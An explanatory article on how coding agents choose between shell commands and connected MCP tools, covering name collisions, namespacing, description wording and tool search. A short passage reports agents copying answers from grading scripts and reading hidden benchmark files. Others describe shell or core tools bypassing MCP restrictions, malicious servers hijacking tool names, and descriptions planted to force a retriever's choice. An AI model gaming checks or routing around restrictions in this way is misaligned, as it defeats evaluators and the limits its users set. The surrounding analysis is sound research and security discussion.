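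To distinguish habit from good judgement, the researcher could vary how well each option works, such as by making shell commands return very long results or fail half the time. An agent using good judgement should switch to the connected tools after a few bad results, while one acting from habit would keep using the shell. The missing credential in the GitHub experiment was an extreme version of this test, and most runs did use the server, but the team also changed the repository between the two experiments.

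Comparing a model before and after training in a shell-only harness would isolate the effect of that training, because both versions have the same pretraining. Few outside researchers can do this with a commercial model, but open models make it possible.

Testing whether the ignored tool is any good requires a different experiment, in which researchers assign its use at random on the same tasks. Some model APIs let a developer force a particular call, so half the trials could begin with a forced call to CodeCompass and the other half could run without the server. The main outcome should be whether the code works, with the number of files opened as a secondary measure. On the import-chain tasks, this would show whether not using the tool was a mistake.

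### When the shell is no substitute

An agent can sometimes reach a service from the shell even if the service has no command-line program. In TheAgentCompany, agents with only a shell sent web requests to the chat, storage and issue-tracking services. Mak and colleagues encouraged some agents to save scripts for later tasks, and those agents wrote small clients, including one for the storage service that they used 122 times. To reach a service this way, an agent needs a network connection, an interface that programs can call, and a credential. If any of these is missing, it has to use the connected tool or do the task without the service.

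Companies sometimes withhold the credential on purpose. Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) defend MCP in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* because an MCP server can hide a database password from the agent, allow some operations and block others, and record who called what. The paper is an analysis by Microsoft staff with no experiment of its own, and it compares a carefully configured server with an unrestricted shell. A read-only database account would provide some of the same protection when an agent uses the shell.

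The protection also disappears if the shell can reach the same service directly. An agent that can run `gh` with a full-access credential isn't bound by the limits on GitHub's MCP server, and the companion experiment suggests that it may well use `gh` without intending to evade them. During development, Mak and colleagues saw agents use the shell less innocently, copying answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or reading the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers had to block access to the repository and encrypt the files.

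For ticket 412, the programmer can keep the tracker's credential in its MCP server. The agent can't guess what the ticket describes, so it will probably call `get_issue`. It is more likely to skip the documentation library, because it can write code from memory without noticing that the library has changed.

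## What goes wrong when two tools share a name or a purpose?

The agent is unlikely to confuse `get_issue` with another tool, because no other tool fetches tickets. Choosing a search tool is harder, because the issue tracker and the documentation library both offer a tool called `search`, the browser can search the web, and the agent can search files from its shell.

When two tools have the same name, the client has to work out which server should receive a call. The client can route calls to tools that do the same job under different names, but the model has to choose which one to use. A connected tool can also resemble a core tool, such as a second file editor, in which case the model has a lot of practice with the core tool and none with the connected one.

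### How often names collide

In September 2025, Microsoft researchers published a survey of 1,470 MCP servers in Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. They took the servers from two public registries, Smithery and Docker's MCP Hub, then started each one and recorded its tools. They report name collisions "between 775 tools". These were the ten most common shared names:

| Tool name | Servers that use it |
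|---|---|
| `search` | 32 |
| `get_user`, `execute_query` | 11 each |
| `list_tables` | 10 |
| `update_task`, `generate_image`, `send_message` | 9 each |
| `execute_command`, `list_tasks`, `search_files` | 8 each |

It isn't clear whether 775 counts tools or distinct names. The survey covered 12,643 tools, so if it counts tools, about 6% of them shared a name with another.

The survey covers the servers listed in registries, not the ones users connect. Only 2.2% of the listed servers have a tool called `search`, so if a user connected four at random, at least two would have one about 0.3% of the time. But servers for software work overlap more than random ones, so collisions are probably much more common in practice.

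### A call that went to the wrong server

A bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, describes a collision between two servers the user had connected, GitHub's and one for Obsidian, a note-taking app. Both offered a tool called `get_file_contents`.

1. The user asked for the contents of an Obsidian note.
2. The model called `get_file_contents`.
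3. Cursor (version 0.48.2) sent the call to GitHub's server.
4. GitHub's tool needs to know who owns the repository, so the call failed with the error "Required parameter 'owner' is missing for tool get_file_contents".

The client caused this failure, and the model probably made a correct call. The bug report doesn't include the call's arguments, but the missing `owner` suggests that the model wrote them for Obsidian's tool, which doesn't use that parameter. The model couldn't specify the server because both tools had the same name. Another user on the thread also blamed Cursor, and pointed out that the protocol makes the client responsible for telling such tools apart. The person who reported the bug knew of no workaround except to give up one of the servers.

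The user was fairly lucky to get an error. If both tools had accepted the same parameters, as two `search` tools that each take a single `query` might, the call would have succeeded and returned results from the wrong service. The agent might then have concluded that the tracker had no ticket about the bug, when it had searched the documentation instead.

An attacker could also cause a name collision on purpose. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI*, some frameworks keep whichever tool connected first. A malicious server that connects first could therefore copy the name of a trusted tool and receive the data meant for that tool. Vaughan cites a public list of MCP vulnerabilities that rates this problem 6 out of 10 for severity.

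Other clients stopped when they encountered duplicate names. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, raises an error when two tools have the same name. Fenner explains in *Namespace MCP server tools* that duplicates used to make whole requests fail in the code editor Zed. Fenner's fix put the server's name before the tool's name in what the model receives and kept the original name in the editor's menus. An error alerts the user to the problem, but it also stops them from using two servers that would otherwise work well together.

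### How clients build names today

The Microsoft researchers asked for formal namespaces in the protocol, so that a tool's full name would include its source. The protocol has since gained naming rules, but it still leaves clients to handle name collisions.

Model Context Protocol's *Specify format for tool names*, the accepted text of a proposal known as SEP-986, recommends names of 1 to 64 characters, using letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and slashes. It permits slashes partly so that a name can include a namespace, as in `user-profile/update`. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allow up to 128 characters and no longer list the slash. They also recommend that clients tell duplicate names apart, for example by adding a server identifier as a prefix. Clients shouldn't rely on a server's self-reported name for this, because two servers can report the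 same one. These are only recommendations, so a client that ignores duplicates still complies with the specification.

Suppose the programmer registers the two servers as `tracker` and `docs`. The products build names for their `search` tools in different ways:

| Client | Tracker's tool | Documentation library's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `mcp__tracker__search` | `mcp__docs__search` |
| Codex | `search`, in namespace `tracker` | `search`, in namespace `docs` |
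| VS Code, in agent files | `tracker/search` | `docs/search` |
| Cursor | `mcp_tracker_search` | `mcp_docs_search` |
| Spring AI | `search` | `alt_1_search` |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code takes the middle part of an MCP tool's name from the name the user gave the server when registering it. This is safer than using the name the server reports for itself, because two entries in the user's settings can't easily share a name.

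Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to produce tool names like Claude Code's. In a test in its source code, from *Sanitize MCP tool names*, a tool called `tool.two` on `server.one` becomes `mcp__server_one__tool_two`. Codex now keeps the server in a separate field of the call, as Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* (2026) describes. Before that change, in April 2026, Codex registered tools in one format if they were in the context from the start and in another if the agent found them through tool search. Some calls failed silently because Codex couldn't match the name to a tool, even though no two tools had the same name.

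The evidence for VS Code is weaker. The source for its slash format is a third-party guide, easingthemes' *MCP Tool Naming*, and the format applies to the files where users list an agent's tools, so the model may receive a different name. The source for the Cursor format is Vaughan, who describes it as a workaround that Cursor adopted.

Spring AI, a Java framework, adds a counter to any repeated tool name, according to its *Package org.springframework.ai.mcp*. The counter lets the client send each call to the right server. But the model can't tell from `alt_1_search` what the tool searches, so it has to rely entirely on the description. A prefix such as `docs` resolves the collision and also hints at what the tool searches.

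### Different names for the same job

The Microsoft survey lists more than 20 names for tools related to web search, including `web_search`, `search_web`, `websearch`, `brave_web_search` and `tavily_web_search`. These names already differ, so adding each server's name as a prefix would make them longer but no easier to choose between.

Sometimes the choice between two similar tools hardly matters, because either search engine would find the page. It matters more if one tool costs money or fails often, or if the two reach different data. According to *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a paper on retrieval, Anthropic has named wrong tool choice and wrong parameters as the most common failures, especially among tools with similar names. This is a vendor's account of its own experience. The tool-count experiments with near-copies suggest that recent models choose well when the request makes the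 right tool clear.

One remedy is to merge the duplicates. *ToolScope* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Oracle that does this automatically. The system converts each tool's signature and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for pairs with a similarity above 0.82. GPT-4o then judges whether the tools in each pair do the same job. If they do, the system links them, and it treats each connected group of tools as a set of duplicates.

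If tool A matches B and B matches C, linking the pairs puts all three in one group, even if A and C do different things. GPT-4o therefore checks each group again and splits it where necessary. For each remaining group, the system keeps the shortest name and has GPT-4o write a new signature and description that cover all the tools in it.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. The score was the share of requests for which the model picked exactly the right tool or set of tools. With GPT-4o as the agent, merging had these effects when the team left out the system's other main component, which reorders search results:

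| Benchmark | Tools before merging | Reduction in tools | Gain in correct selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 400 | 14.0% | 5.0 points |
| SealTools | 4,076 | 2.1% | 22.0 points |
| UltraTool | 1,885 | 25.3% | 7.0 points |

The paper's headline gains of 8.38% to 38.6% are larger because the paper compares the whole system with a basic keyword search over the unmerged tools. On UltraTool, the system gained 38.6 points over keyword search but only 7.9 over embedding-based search, so most of the headline figure for that benchmark comes from better search rather than merging.

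Even the gains in the table probably overstate the benefit to users, because merging also changes the grading. If a benchmark contains two tools that do exactly the same thing but lists only one as correct, a model that picks between them at random scores 50%. After merging, Liu and colleagues relabel the answers so that the merged tool is correct. The same model then scores 100%, although a user would have got the right result every time even before the merge. This may help explain how removing about 86 tools from SealTools raised the score by 22 points. Many SealTools requests need several tools, and a single "wrong" duplicate makes the whole answer count as incorrect.

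The team measured only which tools the model selected, and left tool calls and final answers for later work. A merged description is easy to write, but someone still has to build the tool it describes. *El Agente Forjador* (2026) describes a system that writes its own tools for quantum chemistry. The system merged three pairs of similar tools, which reduced its inventory from 18 to 15. Each tool had features that the other in its pair lacked, so deleting either one would have lost those features. The system wrote new code for each merged tool, and a separate agent checked the code before it deleted the originals.

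That works when all the tools belong to one system. The programmer with four MCP servers can't rewrite their code, and a merged search tool would itself have to select which company receives each query. Turning off one of the duplicates is simpler. Codex, for example, has settings that allow or block individual tools on each server.

### A connected tool that resembles a core tool

The Cursor bug report links to an earlier one about a conflict between Cursor's own `edit_file` and a tool from the Filesystem server. The user who reported that conflict worked around it by specifying the exact tool in Cursor's rules, the standing instructions for the agent.

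A prefix would solve the routing problem here too, since `edit_file` and `mcp__filesystem__edit_file` are different names. It probably also pushes the agent towards the core tool, which keeps the name the model may know from training. That is fine if both tools edit the same files. But if the programmer connected the Filesystem server to restrict which folders the agent can change, the core editor bypasses that restriction, just as `gh` can bypass restrictions set on GitHub's server.

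Restrictions on core tools can also fail by letting other tools through. Codex has a rule that reserves certain operations for its built-in JavaScript tool. Vaughan reports that when OpenAI's developers were changing how Codex names MCP tools, a reviewer worried that a connected tool might get past this rule. His account doesn't establish that it could, but a safeguard that identifies tools by name needs checking whenever the naming scheme changes.

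Tools that have distinct names and work on their own can still make an agent less effective when it has them together. Microsoft researchers call this tool-space interference. The agent might take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

One example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share the work. One agent browses the web, another uses the command line, and a developer might add a third with GitHub's MCP server. The system then has three ways to work with GitHub and has to choose between them at every step. The three can also get out of sync. If one agent switches branches in the browser, the terminal stays on the old branch, and authorizing the MCP server doesn't log the browsing agent in to the website. An agent could therefore fix a bug on the wrong branch even though every call succeeded.

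The researchers offer this as an illustration and didn't measure how often it happens. The best evidence that it matters is indirect. In the office-work experiments described earlier, adding dedicated tools to a shell raised costs without raising scores, which is a mild form of interference.

### Whether prefixes have a cost

Prefixes make names longer, and long names can break calls. The protocol allows names of up to 128 characters, but model APIs can be stricter. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, one user reports that the API rejected a 66-character name because its limit was 64. Another points out that the API doesn't accept dots, which the protocol allows.

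The prefix counts toward the 64-character limit. Developers of Drupal, a web-publishing system, found that a 52-character tool name passed their own 64-character check but could fail in Claude Code, which adds a prefix of 10 to 19 characters or more. ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, automatically shortens its names for the same reason. According to its *MCP Tool Name Shortening*, cutting the server name to `tu` reduces Claude Code's prefix to 9 characters and leaves 55 for the tool. Codex's older code cut off the end of an overlong name and added a hash, a string of characters computed from the full name. This kept the name unique but could remove its most informative part.

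Prefixes might also make tools harder for the model to use, because `mcp__tracker__search` looks unlike the short names in most training harnesses. No published test seems to give a model the same tools with and without prefixes. The closest evidence is the renaming experiment by Lv and colleagues, but adding a server prefix is a smaller change than most of those they tried, because it keeps the original name.

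Some models may also have seen prefixed tool names in training, in which case the prefix could even help by marking a tool as external. Claude Code was one of the harnesses that produced training attempts for Qwen3-Coder-Next, though the Qwen Team doesn't report connecting any MCP servers to it.

A direct test would be easy to run: connect servers whose tool names don't clash, then run the same tasks with the original names, with informative prefixes such as `tracker`, and with meaningless prefixes of the same length. If both kinds of prefix lowered accuracy equally, the likely cause would be that the names are unfamiliar. If only the meaningless prefixes lowered it, the information in a good prefix would be compensating for its unfamiliarity, and users would have a reason to choose server names carefully.

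## How much does the wording of a tool description change the choice?

After the client gives every tool a distinct name, the model still has to choose one that suits the task. For core tools, it can draw on practice from training, even if their definitions are brief. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to build on tools that Claude already understands well, and its main example is the shell. But the agent has probably never called the programmer's documentation library, so it has to rely on the library's description.

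A third-party developer wrote that description, and may have adapted it from text meant for programmers. Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 official MCP servers from companies that also publish a web API, and found that 88.6% used this API for some or all of their tools. They report that 92% implement their tools as bare wrappers, which do little more than pass calls to the API. The median server offers only 19% of the API's operations, so developers do choose which ones to include. But the parameter types and allowed values in GitHub's repository search tool match the API's almost exactly, though its developers renamed the parameter `q` to `query`, which is easier for a model to interpret.

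Here are two invented descriptions of the documentation library's `search` tool:

- **Vague:** "Searches the docs."
- **Precise:** "Searches the documentation of the libraries this project uses, for the installed versions. Use it before calling a library function that may have changed. Does not search tickets or the project's own code."

The precise version could stop the agent from writing a library call from memory, because it gives a reason to check first. Its last sentence should also keep the agent from looking for ticket 412 there.

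### Choosing between identical tools

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wording alone in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. For each of 258 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, they gave the model two copies of the one suitable function. They edited the description of one copy, and the copies otherwise differed only in a number at the end of the name.

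They ran every request with the copies in both orders, because position alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, correctly called the edited copy and then the original:

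| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best tool and the one to use | 78.3% and 10.5% | 66.9% and 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% and 18.6% | 47.7% and 27.1% |
| Usage example | 47.3% and 41.9% | 46.7% and 29.3% |
| Longer text | 49.4% and 37.4% | 38.2% and 38.0% |
| Shorter text | 48.4% and 47.7% | 36.2% and 39.0% |
| Several changes combined | 75.6% and 6.2% | 69.6% and 6.2% |

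When a description was edited to claim that the tool was the best, each model made more than seven times as many correct calls to the edited copy as to the original. A claim that the tool was actively maintained worked much better on GPT-4.1 than on Qwen.

None of these changes made the models more accurate overall. GPT-4.1 called at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases when the descriptions were identical, and in 78.7% to 80.6% with the edits in the table. Adding usage examples made a copy more likely to be called but didn't produce more correct calls, although the requests were simple enough that the models had little need for examples.

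In a larger comparison of ten models, the claim of superiority had the strongest effect on OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. It correctly called the copy with that claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none, so reasoning before the call evidently didn't prevent this effect.

Wording can most easily influence the choice between identical tools, because the model has no other basis for choosing. A seven-to-one ratio is therefore more relevant to the choice between two web search tools from different servers. It doesn't mean that a promotional description would make an agent look for a ticket in the documentation library.

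Clear, accurate wording also attracts calls. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), when several servers offered the same function, models chose the one whose description met the paper's standard 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%. Server developers can also attract calls with dishonest wording.

### What canary tools reveal about newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with identical tools on models from 2026. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) comes closest. It added canary tools to a set of 12 working tools and gave eight models 120 tasks, three times each. A canary tool is an altered copy of a real tool that looks plausible but is wrong for the task in one specific way, so a call to it gives a clue about what the model overlooked.

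The table shows how often models called each kind of canary when it was present. The hosted models are Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Canary | What is wrong with it | Average of six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Claims powers the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description leaves out | 9.4% | 20.9% |
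| Granularity trap | Handles only one case, such as one city's weather | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Returns stored, possibly outdated data | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy | Has an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The semantic decoy is the best test of whether a model read the description. Its name is similar to the real tool's, its parameters are the same, and only its description mentions the stored data. A model that calls it probably chose it by name. The hosted models rarely called it, so they probably read descriptions.

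A model that calls a capability mirage may be making a different mistake, accepting a claim about the tool without asking whether the task needs it. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose `advanced_convert_units`, described as having research-grade accuracy, over `convert_units`. The tools differed in both name and description, so the name may have influenced the choice as much as the description did. Prerequisite blindness provides little evidence about how models read descriptions, because the description leaves out the problem.

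The capability mirage is also the canary that most resembles the boasts that worked in 2025. GPT-4.1, which Faghih and colleagues had also tested, called it in 57.9% of the tasks that included it. When its description was milder but its name was the same, the rate was still 49.2%, so the strongest phrases account for only a small part of the effect.

Some newer models do much better. Across all six kinds, canaries made up an average of 31.1% of GPT-4.1's calls per task, 17.8% of GPT-5.2's, 3.4% of Sonnet 4.6's and 1.0% of Opus 4.8's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, called them only 4.1% of the time, so age isn't the only factor. The large effects in GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are therefore probably a poor guide to the strongest current models. But the problem remains in GPT-5.2, whose task success fell by 11 points when canaries were present. Neither Claude model's success changed measurably.

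### What most descriptions leave out

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools from 103 servers. They borrow the word "smell" from software engineering, where it means a sign of poor design that isn't necessarily a bug. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 counted as a defect:

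| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Doesn't state the tool's limitations | 89.8% |
| Doesn't explain when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Doesn't explain the parameters properly | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56% |

At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of descriptions. The standard was demanding, requiring at least three or four sentences and counting missing examples as a defect, so a short description of a simple tool could fail it and still be adequate. The 56% of descriptions with an unclear purpose are more worrying, because a model can't choose a tool sensibly if the description doesn't make clear what the tool does. Descriptions from official servers were no better than those from community servers.

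Defects in a description can also affect how an agent uses the right tool. Hasan and colleagues describe a Yahoo Finance tool whose description lists `period` and "start and end" as alternatives but never defines "start and end". A model looking up prices for one month last year may request several years of data. Another version of the server defines `start_date` and `end_date` and gives their format, so the model can request only that month.

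### Whether better descriptions help agents finish tasks

The same team had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions of the tools in MCP-Universe, using logs of real calls to add examples and limitations. Four models then attempted the benchmark's tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, rewritten | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
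| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. But the team ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions. The original scores for the other three models come from the MCP-Universe paper, so differences in setup could explain some of the changes.

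In repository management, the part closest to coding work, much of the apparent 15-point gain for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder was probably due to the new setup. In the earlier runs, GPT-4.1 solved 6.1% of these tasks and Qwen3-Coder solved 3.0%. In the new runs with rewritten descriptions, both scored about the same as Qwen3-Next, a much smaller model than Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Next solved 18.2% in the new runs with either the original or the rewritten descriptions.

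The two scores behind GLM-4.5's gain also cover different sets of tasks. The team couldn't run the repository tasks for GLM-4.5 with the new descriptions, and without those tasks its original score would have been about 27%.

The result for Qwen3-Next is the most trustworthy. Its gain of 5.6 points across all tasks was statistically significant, and its score on finance tasks rose from 50% to 65%. It also needed about a quarter fewer steps, whereas the headline finding was that steps increased. Because its context was limited, this model received shorter rewritten descriptions, without parameter explanations or examples. Longer descriptions might have caused the extra steps in the other models, but the different setup could also explain them.

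### When longer descriptions hurt

Success fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject. Three of those declines were a single task each. The fourth, GLM-4.5's drop from 27.3% to 18.2% on web search, coincided with a change of search server. These declines are weak evidence that longer descriptions do harm.

Hasan and colleagues got a clearer comparison by removing parts of the rewritten descriptions. GPT-4.1 solved 57.5% of finance tasks with the full text and 67.5% with only each tool's purpose and usage guidelines. The guidelines for a share-price tool included the useful fact that the end date had to be a day later than one would expect. In the section on limitations, the rewriting model had written a confusing sentence about an unresolved contradiction. The researchers think such sentences made the full version less effective.

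The same cut lowered GPT-4.1's success rate on map and navigation tasks from 31.0% to 20.0%. Removing only the examples made no significant difference in any of the five combinations tested. Descriptions should probably include only facts that a model can't infer from the schema.

Longer descriptions also take up context when the agent never calls the tool. Another 200 tokens in each of the programmer's 52 definitions would add 10,400 tokens to the context if the product loads them all. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), developers reported MCP tools that failed because their descriptions were too long. They also complained of prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions. In products with tool search, very short descriptions may make the right tool harder to find, because the search may rely on them.

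### Anthropic's advice on writing tools

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) recommends describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, spelling out the query format, any specialist terms and how the tool's data fits together. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

In one of its examples, Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to web search queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. Claude was already choosing the right tool, so the new wording changed only what it searched for.

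Anthropic credits precise changes to tool descriptions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record score on SWE-bench Verified, but gives no score from before the changes. The record was probably the 49% that Anthropic reports for late 2024, which the model achieved with only a shell and a text editor. If so, wording can matter even for core tools, though it isn't clear how much.

Anthropic's Slack and Asana tools showed further gains in held-out tests after Claude revised the tools. Claude could change how the tools worked as well as their descriptions, so these gains don't measure the effect of wording alone. The guide also reports that adding a service's name before or after a tool's name had noticeable effects, which varied by model, but it gives no figures.

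Because the effects vary, Anthropic recommends testing each change on realistic tasks. The programmer doesn't control the four servers' code but can still test changes to the descriptions. Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaces a server's descriptions before the model receives them. With a similar component, the programmer could add a sentence on when to use the documentation library, then rerun a few old tickets to see whether the agent consults the library more often and writes better fixes.

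## Does showing the agent fewer tools at a time help?

Even with better descriptions, the agent still has 52 tool definitions in its context. A product can keep most of them out of the context by cutting the default list to a small core, looking up other tools when a task needs them, or letting the agent call tools from a script it writes.

All three usually save tokens. Their effect on success is less consistent, because a short list only helps if it contains the right tool.

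### A smaller core set

GitHub cut the built-in tools in Visual Studio Code from about 40 to 13, which it chose using usage statistics and performance data. These 13 cover repository structure, reading and editing files, searching, and the terminal. GitHub put the remaining built-in tools into four groups, for notebooks, web interaction, the editor's workspace and testing. Each group appears to the model as one "virtual tool", which the model can open to get the definitions of the tools inside.

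GitHub compared the two sets with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs. With the full set, the agent solved 2 to 5 percentage points fewer tasks. It also ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls. Users with the smaller set waited an average of 190 milliseconds less for the first token and 400 milliseconds less for the whole response.

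GitHub tested its own product and doesn't report how many runs it did. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a two-point difference is ten problems, which could be chance, though a five-point difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

The upper end of that range is surprisingly large for 27 extra tools, since the ten models in General AgentBench lost only 3.5 points on the same kind of task with 301 tools connected. The built-in tools probably overlap more with the core ones than those 301 tools do. An agent fixing a bug is unlikely to call a medical calculator, but it might call a testing tool when it could run the tests in the terminal.

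A small core of tools works badly when the task needs a tool outside it. In GitHub's example, a user writes "Fix this bug and merge it into the dev branch." The model often opened the search tools, then the documentation tools, then the local Git tools, before it found the merge tool in the group for GitHub's MCP server. Opening a wrong group adds a round trip and, because it changes the tool list, discards some of the provider's cached work.

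### Looking tools up when a task needs them

GitHub's answer to the wrong-group problem was to choose likely tools before the model starts:

1. Copilot computes an embedding for each tool and groups tools whose embeddings are similar.
2. A language model writes a short summary of each group.
3. When a request arrives, Copilot compares its embedding with those of the tools and groups.
4. Copilot puts the closest matches in the context, even if they belong to a group that the model hasn't opened.

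An earlier version had a language model group the tools. This was slow and expensive, and the model sometimes made too many groups or left some tools out.

GitHub measured how often the right tool was already visible when the model needed it. The rate was 94.5% when embeddings were used to choose the tools, 87.5% when a language model chose them, and 69.0% with a fixed default list. In live use, the tool was already visible to Copilot for 72% of calls in the preview edition of the editor and 19% in the stable edition, which used the old method. The live comparison is less controlled because people who install preview editions may work differently. GitHub does not report the effect of routing on bug fixing separately from the effect of the smaller core tool set.

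With tool search, the agent looks up tools itself. Anthropic introduced its version in November 2025, and Claude Code has since adopted it, according to the developer-tools company Tessl. The agent starts with a search tool that takes up about 500 tokens. When it needs another capability, it writes a query and receives the definitions of three to five matching tools, about 3,000 tokens in all. OpenAI's version, described earlier, also loads definitions on demand.

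In Anthropic's example with more than 50 MCP tools, about as many as the programmer has, tool search reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, it also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

Those are big gains, but outsiders can't check them. Stacklok, which sells a competing product, points out that Anthropic hasn't published the data or the experiments. The figures also don't separate the benefit of fewer options from the benefit of more room in the context.

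Tool search can also miss the tool an agent needs. Arcade, another company that sells infrastructure for agents, tried Anthropic's tool search on about 4,000 tools and reports that it retrieved the right one only about 60% of the time. Arcade has a commercial interest in that result, but an independent experiment found a similar weakness in a different retriever. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used embeddings to pick candidate tools from a simulated set of servers with real distractors added. The retriever's recall of the needed tools was 65% with 200 tools in the inventory and 44% with 2,000.

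The harness determines what happens after a miss. In Rai's first design, the agent could ask for more tools as often as it liked. In some attempts it made 23 requests and used 900,000 tokens, and with 2,000 tools it completed only four of ten tasks. Rai then had the agent search the full inventory again after a miss and limited it to two further requests. It completed nine of ten tasks, and the average time per task fell from 223 seconds to 16. Ten tasks are too few to estimate completion rates precisely, but the drop in time is hard to attribute to luck.

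### A relevant tool isn't always the one needed next

Retrievers usually select tools whose descriptions resemble the request. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, argue that this is the wrong criterion for tasks with several steps. If a user asks to move a dentist appointment, `update_event` matches the request well, but the agent must first get the appointment's identifier from `search_events`.

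They tested several filters on 102 invented tasks involving calendars, email and files, with 100 tools and four models. These averages cover all four models:

| Tools the agent saw at each step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| The 10 best keyword matches | 72% | 5,039 |
| The 5 best keyword matches | 61% | 4,407 |
| Every tool whose required inputs were available | 65% | 4,354 |
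| The next tool on the shortest path to the goal | 99% | 2,405 |

A shorter tool list does not always help. In the clearest example, shortlisting tools by keyword cut token use by about 80%, but the agent succeeded less often than it did with no filter.

The 99% in the last row is a poor guide to what ordinary products can achieve, because Babu and Iyer gave their filter a formal list of what each tool requires and produces, along with the task's starting state and goal. A planning algorithm could then work out the next tool and show the model only that one, so the model only had to fill in the arguments. Few MCP servers come with such information, and the goal of a bug fix is much harder to write down as a set of variables.

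The averages also combine very different results for different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks with all 100 tools and 94% with the planning filter, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way. Filtering couldn't raise Sonnet's success rate, but it saved tokens and removed the remaining wrong calls.

On ticket 412, a search based on the request would probably find the tracker's tools, because the request mentions a ticket. It would be less likely to find the documentation library, because the agent learns that it needs the documentation only after reading the ticket and seeing which library function is failing. The agent would then have to search again in the middle of the task.

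Promotional wording in a tool's description can also affect the retriever, which selects tools before the coding model sees them. Rai added a malicious tool with instructions in its description to select it for every task. A language model used as the retriever included the tool in all 39 tasks, and a smaller model trained to score each tool separately included it in 62% of them. The result depends on the wording, since two milder descriptions had no effect on the language model. But a short list evidently doesn't protect a user from a malicious server.

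### How long should the shortlist be?

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it would be even if the retriever chose at random. Researchers at Meta therefore propose measuring a retriever against chance. Their metric, from *The 99% Success Paradox*, is called Bits-over-Random (BoR):

*BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)*

*P_obs* is the share of requests for which the list contains at least one relevant tool. *P_rand* is the share that a random list of the same length would achieve. For an inventory of *N* tools, of which *R* are relevant, and a list of *K*:

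*P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)*

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the probability that a random list misses every relevant tool. A score of 0 means the retriever did no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles its performance relative to chance.

Suppose an agent has 58 tools and 4 of them are relevant. There are 54 irrelevant tools, so the chance that 5 random picks are all irrelevant is

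*(54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50) / (58 × 57 × 56 × 55 × 54) ≈ 0.69*

A random list of 5 therefore includes a relevant tool about 31% of the time. The best possible BoR follows from dividing 1 by that chance:

| Tools shown | Chance that a random list succeeds | Best possible BoR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

Showing all 58 tools always succeeds, so a 100% success rate at that length doesn't measure how good the retriever is. Even at 20 tools, a perfect retriever is hard to tell from a random one.

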